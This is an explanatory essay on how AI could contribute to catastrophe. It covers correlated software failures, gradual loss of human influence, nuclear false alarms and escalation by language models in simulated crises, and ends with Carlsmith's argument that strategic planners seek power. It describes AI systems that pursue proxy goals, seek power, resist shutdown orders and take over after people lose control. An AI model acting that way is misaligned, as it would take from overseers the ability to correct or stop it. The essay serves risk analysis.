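Electricity grids show that shutting down part of a system can itself cause harm. In August 2003, several power lines in Ohio failed while a software fault kept alarms from reaching the control room. Circuit breakers then disconnected overloaded lines, as they should, but the electricity flowed into neighbouring lines and overloaded those as well. Most of the collapse took only a few minutes, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Operators restored most of the power within two days, so the blackout was far from an existential catastrophe. A much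 larger failure could be harder to repair if it damaged equipment or if repair crews depended on AI systems that had also lost power.

War is the most plausible way for a fast interaction to cause permanent harm on a global scale. Two military systems could each treat the other's precautions as preparations for an attack and respond with precautions of their own. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. The models were older and the stakes were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how current military systems would behave. Hammond and colleagues also point out that reliable AI might avoid some of the errors of judgement that lead people into wars.

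Before such a loop could end in nuclear war, a person would normally have to decide to launch. That slows the loop, but a person with only a few minutes to decide may rely on what the machines report. In 2003 a US missile defence system in Iraq mistook a British aircraft for a threat. Its operators had one minute to overrule it but trusted it, and the missile killed both crew members. Nobody could undo the strike, and there is no equivalent of a financial exchange with the authority to pause two hostile armies. Rival governments would have to agree on a pause before a crisis, and each would need a way to check that the other's systems had stopped.

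## Slow loss of human influence through competition

Several researchers argue that people could lose influence if AI gradually takes over the work that makes companies and governments depend on people, even if no AI system tries to take control. If this took decades, people would have plenty of time to respond, unlike in a market crash or a missile launch, but they could lose the power to respond during that time.

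### How people could lose influence

People exert some of their influence deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it matters even more that institutions can't function without people. Someone in a rich city can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the customer has earned money too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator has some reason to keep them alive and cooperative.

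AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people through a series of reasonable decisions. A delivery company might let a program plan its routes, then choose its suppliers, and later decide whom to hire. Each change saves money, and rivals that keep people in these jobs have to copy it or lose business. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to do, and companies stop paying for the training, so skills start to disappear before the machines have fully replaced anyone. As wages shrink relative to the economy, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and governments depend less on their taxes. People then have less money and bargaining power to oppose the next change.

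Suppose companies that require a person to approve major decisions produce half of an economy's output and grow by 3% a year, while companies that let AI decide produce the other half and grow by 8%. After 50 years, the companies with human approval are more than four times as large, but their share of output has fallen from 50% to under 9%. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, because people get richer while controlling less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

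The example depends heavily on how much human approval slows growth. If growth fell only from 8% to 7.9%, those companies would still have about 49% of the economy after 50 years.

People might get little warning from their wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first, then collapse before machines can do every task. During the years when workers could most easily change the course of automation, they might take their rising pay as evidence that it was good for them.

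The closest precedent for governments is a state funded by oil, which needs taxpayers less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. But political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, reported in 2011 that it does not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

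People could also try to use one institution to repair another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent a lot of poverty. But people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such a policy would move the problem from the economy to the state.

### Four accounts of the danger

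Researchers who describe a slow loss of human influence disagree about what drives it and whether it requires faulty AI. *What failure looks like* (2019), an influential early account by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, starts from the fact that it is easier to train AI to pursue goals people can measure than goals they can't. For example, a police force could train a system to reduce the number of reported crimes, and the system might do this by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. People have always had trouble with targets like this, but AI could pursue them much more effectively.

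At first, people notice the bad results and choose better measures. As the world becomes more complicated, the results become harder to judge, and AI gets better at producing whatever people will approve of. Profits and reported satisfaction may keep rising even though people can no longer steer society. Christiano also describes AI systems that seek influence, but Carlsmith's argument already covers those. Both parts of Christiano's account assume that people have failed to make AI do what they intend.

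Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts more of the blame on competition. He imagines software that recommends business decisions and soon does most of a manager's job. Companies that use it outperform the rest, and the most automated ones begin to trade mainly with each other. Together they can mine materials and build and run factories without outside help, forming a network that Critch calls the production web. It sells people plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that consumers have been harmed. By the time people realise that the network isn't serving their long-term interests, they depend on it too much to stop it. It eventually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

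Critch then describes variants of the story that end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with loose rules attract business from countries with strict ones. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He calls such a process "robust agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. Shutting down one company would therefore achieve little if another took its place.

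Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea from companies to governments and culture. Harmful ideas have so far needed people to spread them, and this limits the harm because a movement that kills all its followers dies out. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, an idea could spread even if it was terrible for people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations online, these entered the training data of later models, and now a few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. But Sydney did little harm, and AI companies now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour, so it is also an example of successful correction.

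In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over, and Toby Ord has argued that an existential catastrophe has to be decisive. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. People usually treat these harms as ethical or social problems rather than threats to humanity's existence.

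| Account | What drives the change | Does the AI do what its users intend? | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | AI pursues goals that are easy to measure | No | People can't steer society |
| Critch | Companies compete to produce more | Mostly | Machines use up what people need to live |
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI replaces the people institutions depend on | It may | People permanently lose influence, and perhaps their means of survival |
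| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society | It varies | A shock causes permanent collapse |

Better training methods could prevent much of what Christiano describes in his account of measurable goals. They would do less about the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can arise even if every system follows its instructions. A society that recovered well from shocks would be safer from a collapse, but it could still lose influence even if its economy never collapsed.

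### Why no AI has to seek power

The delivery company has one program that finds short routes and another that ranks job applicants. Neither has to model power to do its job, and the company uses them because they are cheap. A strategically aware planner could take over the same jobs for the same reason. Competition can therefore remove people from decisions whether the replacement is an APS system or a much simpler program.

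Carlsmith lists making people more reliant on AI among the things a power-seeking system might do. In the slow route, people become reliant because they like the service, without the system trying to make them so. Carlsmith also says in a footnote that human abilities limit today's companies, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to fully automated companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove these constraints.

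The correction argument assumes that people stay able and willing to withdraw a failing system, but over a slow loss of influence they could lose both the ability and the will. If the software that fails town B had been in charge for 30 years, there might be no engineers left who could run the grid by hand. People might also be unwilling to switch the software off, even if they disliked depending on it, because the first effect would be a blackout. In one of Critch's variants, governments can't close the automated companies without a civil war against the people who rely on them.

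People can depend on a system without losing control of it, however. Modern cities can't function without electricity, but people still decide who supplies it, how much pollution is acceptable and what it costs. People would lose influence permanently only if, in most countries, they could no longer redirect the systems they depend on.

Some descriptions of the danger focus on lost income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from widespread AI use to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing how AI enters society and from meeting people's needs. These measures would address absolute disempowerment, but people with a generous guaranteed income could still have no say in how society develops.

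### Would good advisers prevent it?

Christiano objected to Critch's story that an AI that served its users well should warn them if they were about to lose control. He asked why a well-aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain the situation to the board, or put as much effort into protecting the owners' food and oxygen as into supplying its factories. He thought an AI that did neither was misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the story needed no new explanation.

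Critch replied that the board might have asked not to be consulted. In his scenario, the AI at first checks its decisions with the board regularly. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act alone more often. The AI warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to do so alone, and competition law may discourage them from agreeing to it.

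The boards already understand this problem, so honest advice doesn't solve it. Good advisers could still help by drafting an agreement and finding ways to check that everyone keeps it. An agreement would also be easier to reach if companies lost very little by consulting people. Christiano thinks they lose very little by preserving human values, since a company can compete as hard as its rivals and still let its owners decide what to do with the proceeds. Critch agrees that the loss is tiny in the long run, but expects companies that ignore human values to gain a decisive lead early on. Both could be right about different industries. Waiting an hour for a person's approval would ruin a high-speed trading firm but would hardly matter to a housebuilder.

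### Owners and voters

People could keep their legal powers even if nobody needed their work. Shareholders could still replace a company's management, and voters could still elect a government that changed the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these powers may come to mean little. If politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain what they mean, they may still formally make every decision while understanding very little of what they decide.

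Ownership doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its very strong starting position. The comparison is only partly worrying, because many aristocrats stayed rich and their power went to other people. But most people would start in a much weaker position than the aristocracy, because they own few shares and live mainly on their wages.

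Pensioners, however, are evidence that votes can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. Most of them no longer work, but Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve retired people, take up about a third of US federal spending. Politicians protect these programmes partly because older people vote in large numbers. But pensioners also benefit from living among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, and they might have less protection in a country where almost nobody worked.

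### Whether the loss would last without power-seeking

In a discussion of Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that a world could stay partly under human control for long. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and to reverse harms such as manipulative social media feeds. If they had already lost the power to reverse such harms, matters would get worse until AI controlled the armies as well. He could also imagine a mixed outcome in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its own AI systems.

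Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after people lost the ability to steer events. He had left it out because he thought people should concentrate on the earlier period, when they could still do something. On this view, the slow loss of influence is mostly the first stage of an AI takeover. Carlsmith's estimate would then already include much of the risk, because power-seeking systems would complete the catastrophe.

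But a loss of influence might last without any unintended power-seeking. If a few people owned nearly everything and automated police enforced their property rights, the police would be working as their designers intended. Rival countries could also stay automated because each feared losing a war if it put people back in charge. Critch describes the production web's facilities as well defended. If the machines resist a lawful order to shut down, they are seeking power in Carlsmith's sense, but if guards, lawyers and customers protect the facilities because they benefit from them, people are keeping the system in place.

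This kind of stability depends on people continuing to want the arrangement, or on machines that follow old orders after everyone has changed their minds. Over centuries, either might fail, and people might then recover their influence. This is a reason to think a permanent loss is less likely if AI systems don't seek power, though people who had lost their income or food supply might not survive long enough to benefit.

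### Giving up power by choice

People might also hand over power because they want to. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted more attention to this possibility. Carlsmith's premises count only power that AI systems seek against their designers' intentions, so they don't cover a government that knowingly puts an AI in charge.

Carlsmith says that sharing power with AI, especially with conscious and cooperative systems, may ultimately be right, but he thinks people should choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. Another reviewer, the philosopher Christian Tarsney, thought it plausible that in some scenarios where AI disempowers people, people should have given it power anyway.

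Slow loss of human influence is hard to classify because people can choose every step without choosing the result. Shoppers in a small town may all switch to a cheaper supermarket outside the centre, and then be sorry when the shops in the centre close. Nobody forced them to switch, but they never had a chance to decide together whether the savings were worth it. A deliberate handover would require a decision about the whole change while people could still refuse it.

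### What researchers should work on

Critch wants research to focus on relations among many people and many AI systems, while Carlsmith gives priority to making individual systems reliable. Carlsmith doesn't defend this priority, but one argument for it is that people with reliable AI could ask it to design the agreements they need. Critch's main argument is that work on relations has more need of extra researchers. Companies already have a commercial reason to make AI do what they want, because customers won't pay for a system that ignores them, but they have much less reason to pay for an agreement that would slow down the whole industry. The two arguments could both be correct, because the more important problem may have less need of extra researchers.

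Critch also thinks the danger is much greater than Carlsmith's figures suggest. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that, once AI reaches general human ability, people will gradually cede control to it and die out as a result. This is a personal judgement about a long series of events, and it depends on people failing to respond in time.

### Opposition and the available measurements

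Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In their scenarios, each harm tends to worsen the next but rarely provokes a response that slows the process. People often resist changes that threaten their work or way of life, and protest movements, political backlash or conflict could change the course of events. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's point that people decide whether to use the possibilities a technology opens up.

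This is a good reason not to treat the scenarios as forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to explain why AI surveillance and automated security forces could make it ineffective. Opposition would work best early on, since a strike achieves little if the company can replace the strikers immediately. Jedlička gives some reason to expect early opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. Early opposition could prevent a slow loss of influence, but it could also lead to a serious conflict.

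Existing statistics give only indirect evidence of how far this loss of influence has gone. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of US GDP as stable at around 60% for more than a century. A different official series, for nonfarm businesses, averaged about 64% from 1947 to 2000 and had fallen to about 58% by 2010. That was long before modern language models, so a falling share need not result from AI. A stable share wouldn't prove that people were still in charge either, because managers could still be paid while approving whatever a program recommended.

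Tax data have a similar limitation. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, which suggests that the government still depends heavily on people's earnings. But income tax also falls on investment profits, so this share could stay high even if wages shrank. The V-Dem Institute, which rates how democratic countries are, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, but the decline of democracy began before generative AI and has many other causes.

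Kulveit and colleagues propose more informative measures, such as AI's share of GDP counted separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. These would still show only how much people had delegated, not whether they could take it back. An organisation could test that directly by switching a system off for a day and doing the work without it, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand.

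## Automated errors repeated at scale

A program with no goals can do a great deal of harm if it makes the same mistake in many places. Four factors determine how much:

- The authority people give it. A program that suggests a drug dose is less dangerous than one that controls the pump.
- Its speed, which affects how many decisions go wrong before anybody notices.
- The number of copies that share the fault.
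- How tightly coupled its surroundings are. In a tightly coupled system the parts depend on one another with little slack, so one failure quickly causes others.

A program doesn't need all four to cause serious harm. A slow program with enough authority can ruin many lives, and one with little authority can halt airports if millions of copies crash at once.

### Many copies with one fault

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a program that fails, on average, one year in 1,000. Together, the hospitals would average one failure a year, whether or not the failures have a common cause.

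If each of the 1,000 programs fails for its own reasons, ten or more will fail in the same year only about once in nine million years. If they all share one fault, all 1,000 will fail together in one year out of 1,000, and none will fail in the other 999. Hospitals can cope with a few failures by sending patients to their neighbours, but not when the neighbours' programs have failed too.

A common fault matters even if it accounts for only 1% of each program's risk. If the rest of the risk is independent, all 1,000 programs will still fail together about once in 100,000 years, roughly 90 times as often as ten independent failures would coincide.

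Shared faults are also harder to learn from. Over ten years, a regulator would see about ten independent failures and could investigate each one. With a fully shared fault, the regulator would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures and might reasonably conclude that the program was safe. Carlsmith's correction argument relies partly on people learning from small accidents, but the first accident from a fully shared fault may be the largest possible.

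Buying from several suppliers helps only if their products fail in different ways. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

### The CrowdStrike outage

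On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a configuration file for its program that detects intruders on Windows computers. One rule in the file referred to a 21st item of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing item, the computer crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st position, so tests had never exposed the problem. The software that checked new files had been written as if the program supplied all 21 items.

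Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million computers crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency phone lines stopped working. The House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *An Outage Strikes* (2025), includes an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses, about 0.5% of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

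AI did not cause the outage. CrowdStrike's program contains machine-learning models, but the company describes the faulty content as "separate and distinct" from them. The fault did so much damage because the program ran in the most privileged part of the operating system and CrowdStrike sent the file to all its customers at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not restart properly, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 99% were working again by 29 July.

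CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, so that a fault should show up on a few machines first. Its competitor Symantec started doing this after a similar failure in 2007, which suggests that companies don't always learn from each other's accidents. Governments can be slow as well. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024) reports that agencies had not yet carried out 528 of the 1,624 cybersecurity recommendations that GAO, the US government's auditor, had made since 2010.

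### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, a scheme Australia's government introduced in the mid-2010s to recover overpaid benefits, caused harm over years. It used a simple formula and no AI. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the other half. The formula assigned this person an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, which made the honest reports look false. The government then demanded repayment unless the person could prove the debt was wrong, which often meant finding old payslips.

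Staff used to check such discrepancies themselves, in about 20,000 cases a year. At its peak, the automated scheme handled about 20,000 cases a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

Many victims complained early on, and tribunals ruled against individual debts, but the government defended the scheme until it conceded a court case in November 2019. The scheme lasted because the people with the authority to stop it wanted the money and said it was lawful, not because the software was hard to switch off.

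### The strike on the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Later press accounts of the Pentagon's investigation report that 123 children died.

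The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the compound until a wall was built between 2013 and 2016. American intelligence records still listed the site as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the investigation, says an analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

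In this case, the US military used an AI system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and recommends targets and weapons. According to Military Times, Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though teams could check different targets at the same time.

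Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some staff had relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also said that the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time for checks, and mentioned cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, a response also quoted in Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. If both accounts are accurate, these staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir didn't consider its responsibility.

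The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, so the public knows of them mainly through unnamed officials. The reports don't show that AI chose the school by itself. Former military officials blamed the people who had given Maven out-of-date information. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government denies this.

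A very similar mistake happened in May 1999, long before such systems existed, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy's old address, and an analyst's doubts did not stop the strike. AI could make this kind of error more common by helping the same number of staff approve more targets. If one target in 1,000 depends on a dangerously outdated record, a force that hits 50 targets a day can expect such an error about every 20 days, while a force that hits 1,000 a day can expect one daily.

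### False warnings and nuclear weapons

A mistaken nuclear launch could threaten humanity's survival, while even many strikes like the one at Minab would not. The most direct route to such a launch begins with a false warning of an attack. Leaders believe they have only a few minutes to respond, and they trust the warning enough to launch their own missiles, which nobody can call back.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system, which had no AI in the modern sense, signalled that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm. According to Physics Today, he did so because a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the satellites, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

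The timing made the alarm more dangerous. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, add that the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe and that NATO was preparing a military exercise.

Tension makes a warning more believable. Suppose a system detects every real attack, gives one false alarm every ten years, and faces a surprise attack once in 1,000 years. Then only about one alarm in 100 is real, so leaders have good reason to wait. If a crisis makes an attack 50 times as likely, one alarm in three is real, even though the equipment is no more reliable.

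Petrov may not have been the only safeguard against war. At least three more levels of command would have assessed the warning, and the Soviet Union would probably not have launched missiles before it detected nuclear explosions on its territory. According to a Lowy Institute commentary, Soviet leaders would presumably also have wanted more than one source, but they would have thought they had only minutes to decide.

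Independent sources give strong protection against false alarms. If two kinds of sensor each give a false reading in one check out of 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one check out of a million. Sunlight on clouds could cause a false reading from the satellites but not from the radar. An AI system that combined both sources into a single assessment might weaken this protection, because one fault could make it misreport both sets of readings. Officers who saw only the assessment would have nothing to compare it with. However, better software might have recognised the reflected sunlight and prevented the alarm.

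People also become less watchful when a machine is monitoring for them. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer aid. The aid usually worked but failed to point out certain events. Students using it noticed 59% of those events, while students without it noticed 97%. Military officers have far more training, but they also trust machines that are wrong, as the crew of the American missile battery did when it shot down a British aircraft in 2003.

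A nuclear war might fall short of an existential catastrophe. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other scientists think that much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Even if Xia's estimate is right, billions of people would survive, though nobody knows whether they could rebuild. But an automated error that started a nuclear war would come closer than any other to permanently harming humanity as a whole.

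### Language models in simulated crises

One concern is that language models will summarise intelligence and suggest options for the people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. This is more immediate than the concern that a model will make the decision itself, which no nuclear-armed state is known to allow.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a list of actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the crises.

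GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. The median of its most severe action in each game was 175 without a deadline, roughly nuclear posturing, and 900 with one, above the level for threatening an all-out strike. Simulated accidents occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent was not told. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

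Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The games also had winners, which encouraged the models to keep pressing their opponents. The study had no human players for comparison.

Models looked much more restrained in Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) than in Payne's results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* asked eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises or conflicts. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers to the crisis questions, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22%, depending on the model. They had no opponent and made only one decision at a time, which may explain much of the difference.

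The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Pressure in the wording had a smaller effect than in Payne's games. When the question said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by at most about 8 percentage points.

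An adviser can discover this kind of inconsistency by asking a model the same question several times. But repetition won't reveal a tendency that appears in every run, and neither will a second model that shares it. Payne's three models came from three different companies, and none of them conceded anything. A leader who consulted all three might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

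Both studies used models that are now fairly old, and neither tested whether leaders would follow the advice. They give good reason to test a model before using it in a crisis, but provide little evidence of how much AI has changed the probability of nuclear war.

### What promises of human control cover

Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this in November 2024. After Donald Trump met Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

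These are political promises, not treaties, and they give countries no way to check each other's compliance. They publicly commit the leaders not to build a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. But they set no minimum time for a person to decide, and they don't limit the use of AI for detecting attacks, interpreting intelligence or drawing up options. A leader could therefore approve a launch within three minutes because of a faulty AI assessment without breaking the promise.

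The Minab strike shows that human control guarantees little when people lack good information. The head of US Central Command said that people had the final say over what to attack and when, but the missiles still hit a school. A promise to keep warnings from different sensors separate until they reach the person in charge would address the danger more directly than a promise of human control, though other countries would find it hard to verify.

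### AI as a risk factor

In all these cases, the program did most of its harm through something else, such as a missile or a government's power to collect debts. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) applies this idea to existential risk. It takes the term "risk factor" from Toby Ord, who uses it for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one, even though it may not cause one directly. War between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

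Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways in which existing AI could be a risk factor. Rivalry over AI could increase tension between nuclear-armed states and draw money and attention away from other dangers. AI that spreads false information could make people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic or support action on climate change. AI could also help someone design a pathogen, though that would be deliberate misuse, not an error. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to have little effect on natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, except that a divided or distracted society would respond to them less well.

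The paper identifies possible causes without estimating how large their effects are. Some of the links may be weak. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, for example, found that ranked feeds had no measurable effect on polarisation. The paper also mostly leaves out the benefits of AI, such as faster vaccine development, so it can't show whether AI increases existential risk overall.

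AI can add to the danger even if it works exactly as its maker promised, because institutions change when they get new tools. Staff who expect software to catch outdated intelligence may stop looking for it themselves, and commanders may order more strikes because the software makes this possible. Minab does support the objection that the risk lies in the institutions and the AI is incidental. Better record-keeping and more time for checks might have saved the school, whatever software the planners used, and much of the remedy is therefore ordinary good management.

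A catastrophe can have more than one cause, so AI can add to the risk of nuclear war even though the same critic could attribute that risk to nuclear weapons. A false warning could not start a nuclear war without the weapons, and sunlight on clouds can cause a false warning without any AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential nuclear war this century is 1% without AI in military decision-making and 1.2% with it. Removing either the AI or the weapons would remove the extra 0.2 percentage points. Someone adding up existential risks can list those points under AI or under nuclear war, but listing them under both would overstate the total. Nobody has measured the real difference, and it could be negative if AI prevents more false alarms than it causes.

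## Why a strategically aware planner might not seek power

A system can have all three APS properties and still not seek power. Carlsmith's definition requires only that the system plan with an understanding of what power would do. Instrumental convergence is the separate claim that such a system will tend to seek power. If that claim is wrong for most systems, capable planners could become common without the danger his argument describes.

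### The claim and the reason for it

Carlsmith argues that if an APS system sometimes plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, people should expect by default that it isn't fully PS-aligned. This means that on at least one physically possible input, it would seek power in ways its designers did not intend. The system may never receive that input, so the claim could be true of a system that stays practically PS-aligned for as long as it is used.

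The main reason to think such a planner would seek power is that power helps with almost any objective. Money, computing power and continued operation all give an agent more options, so it is more likely to have one that leads to the outcome it prefers. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. The hiders locked the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. However, nobody had tried to discourage this behaviour, and it is unclear how much either team planned.

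Some critics argue that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI will have a different history. Carlsmith answers that his argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on human nature. But he takes one version of the objection seriously. Human evolution involved no effort to prevent power-seeking, whereas AI developers will try to prevent it and may find that fairly easy.

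Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about a wide variety of APS systems, so it can have exceptions. He also lists it among the points where the concepts in his argument are most likely to mislead.

### Planners that would be exceptions

The grid AI that cuts off town B during certain storms could be a simple program, but Carlsmith also imagines it as a full APS system that plans strategically to send electricity only to town A. It could work out that more computers would improve its calculations, or that engineers will remove it once people in town B complain. But it never considers a plan that involves hacking into computers or stopping the engineers.

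Training might produce a system like this, because developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice. That could teach the system to avoid such plans even if its objectives still have other faults. Carlsmith says this would be great news if it were easy, but he suspects it would be "a delicate dance". The system would have to use a broad and accurate model of the world to find ways of supplying town A, while consistently overlooking those that involve gaining power.

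Ben Garfinkel suggested that people do something similar with murder, which most of them hardly ever consider as a way to get what they want. Carlsmith replies that murder would rarely get them what they want, because most people care about not killing anyone and also have many practical reasons to avoid it. He expects sociopaths in a violent and lawless place, who might gain from murder, to consider it much more often.

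Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes two reasons why an agent might never consider a plan. Someone fetching a coffee doesn't think of taking over the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea if somebody suggested it. A sociopath might not think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would do it if the idea occurred to him. A grid system that resembles the sociopath is safe only until a wider search or an unusual input brings up the plan.

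A system could also consider seeking power and reject the idea because its objectives count heavily against doing so. The grid system would still favour town A, but it would give any plan to seize computers a very bad score. In 2021 Carlsmith thought building such a system would be about as hard as giving a system good objectives in general. He was more hopeful in the 2024 essay, suggesting that fairly imprecise training against lying or harming people might sometimes be enough if the AI has only a few routes to power.

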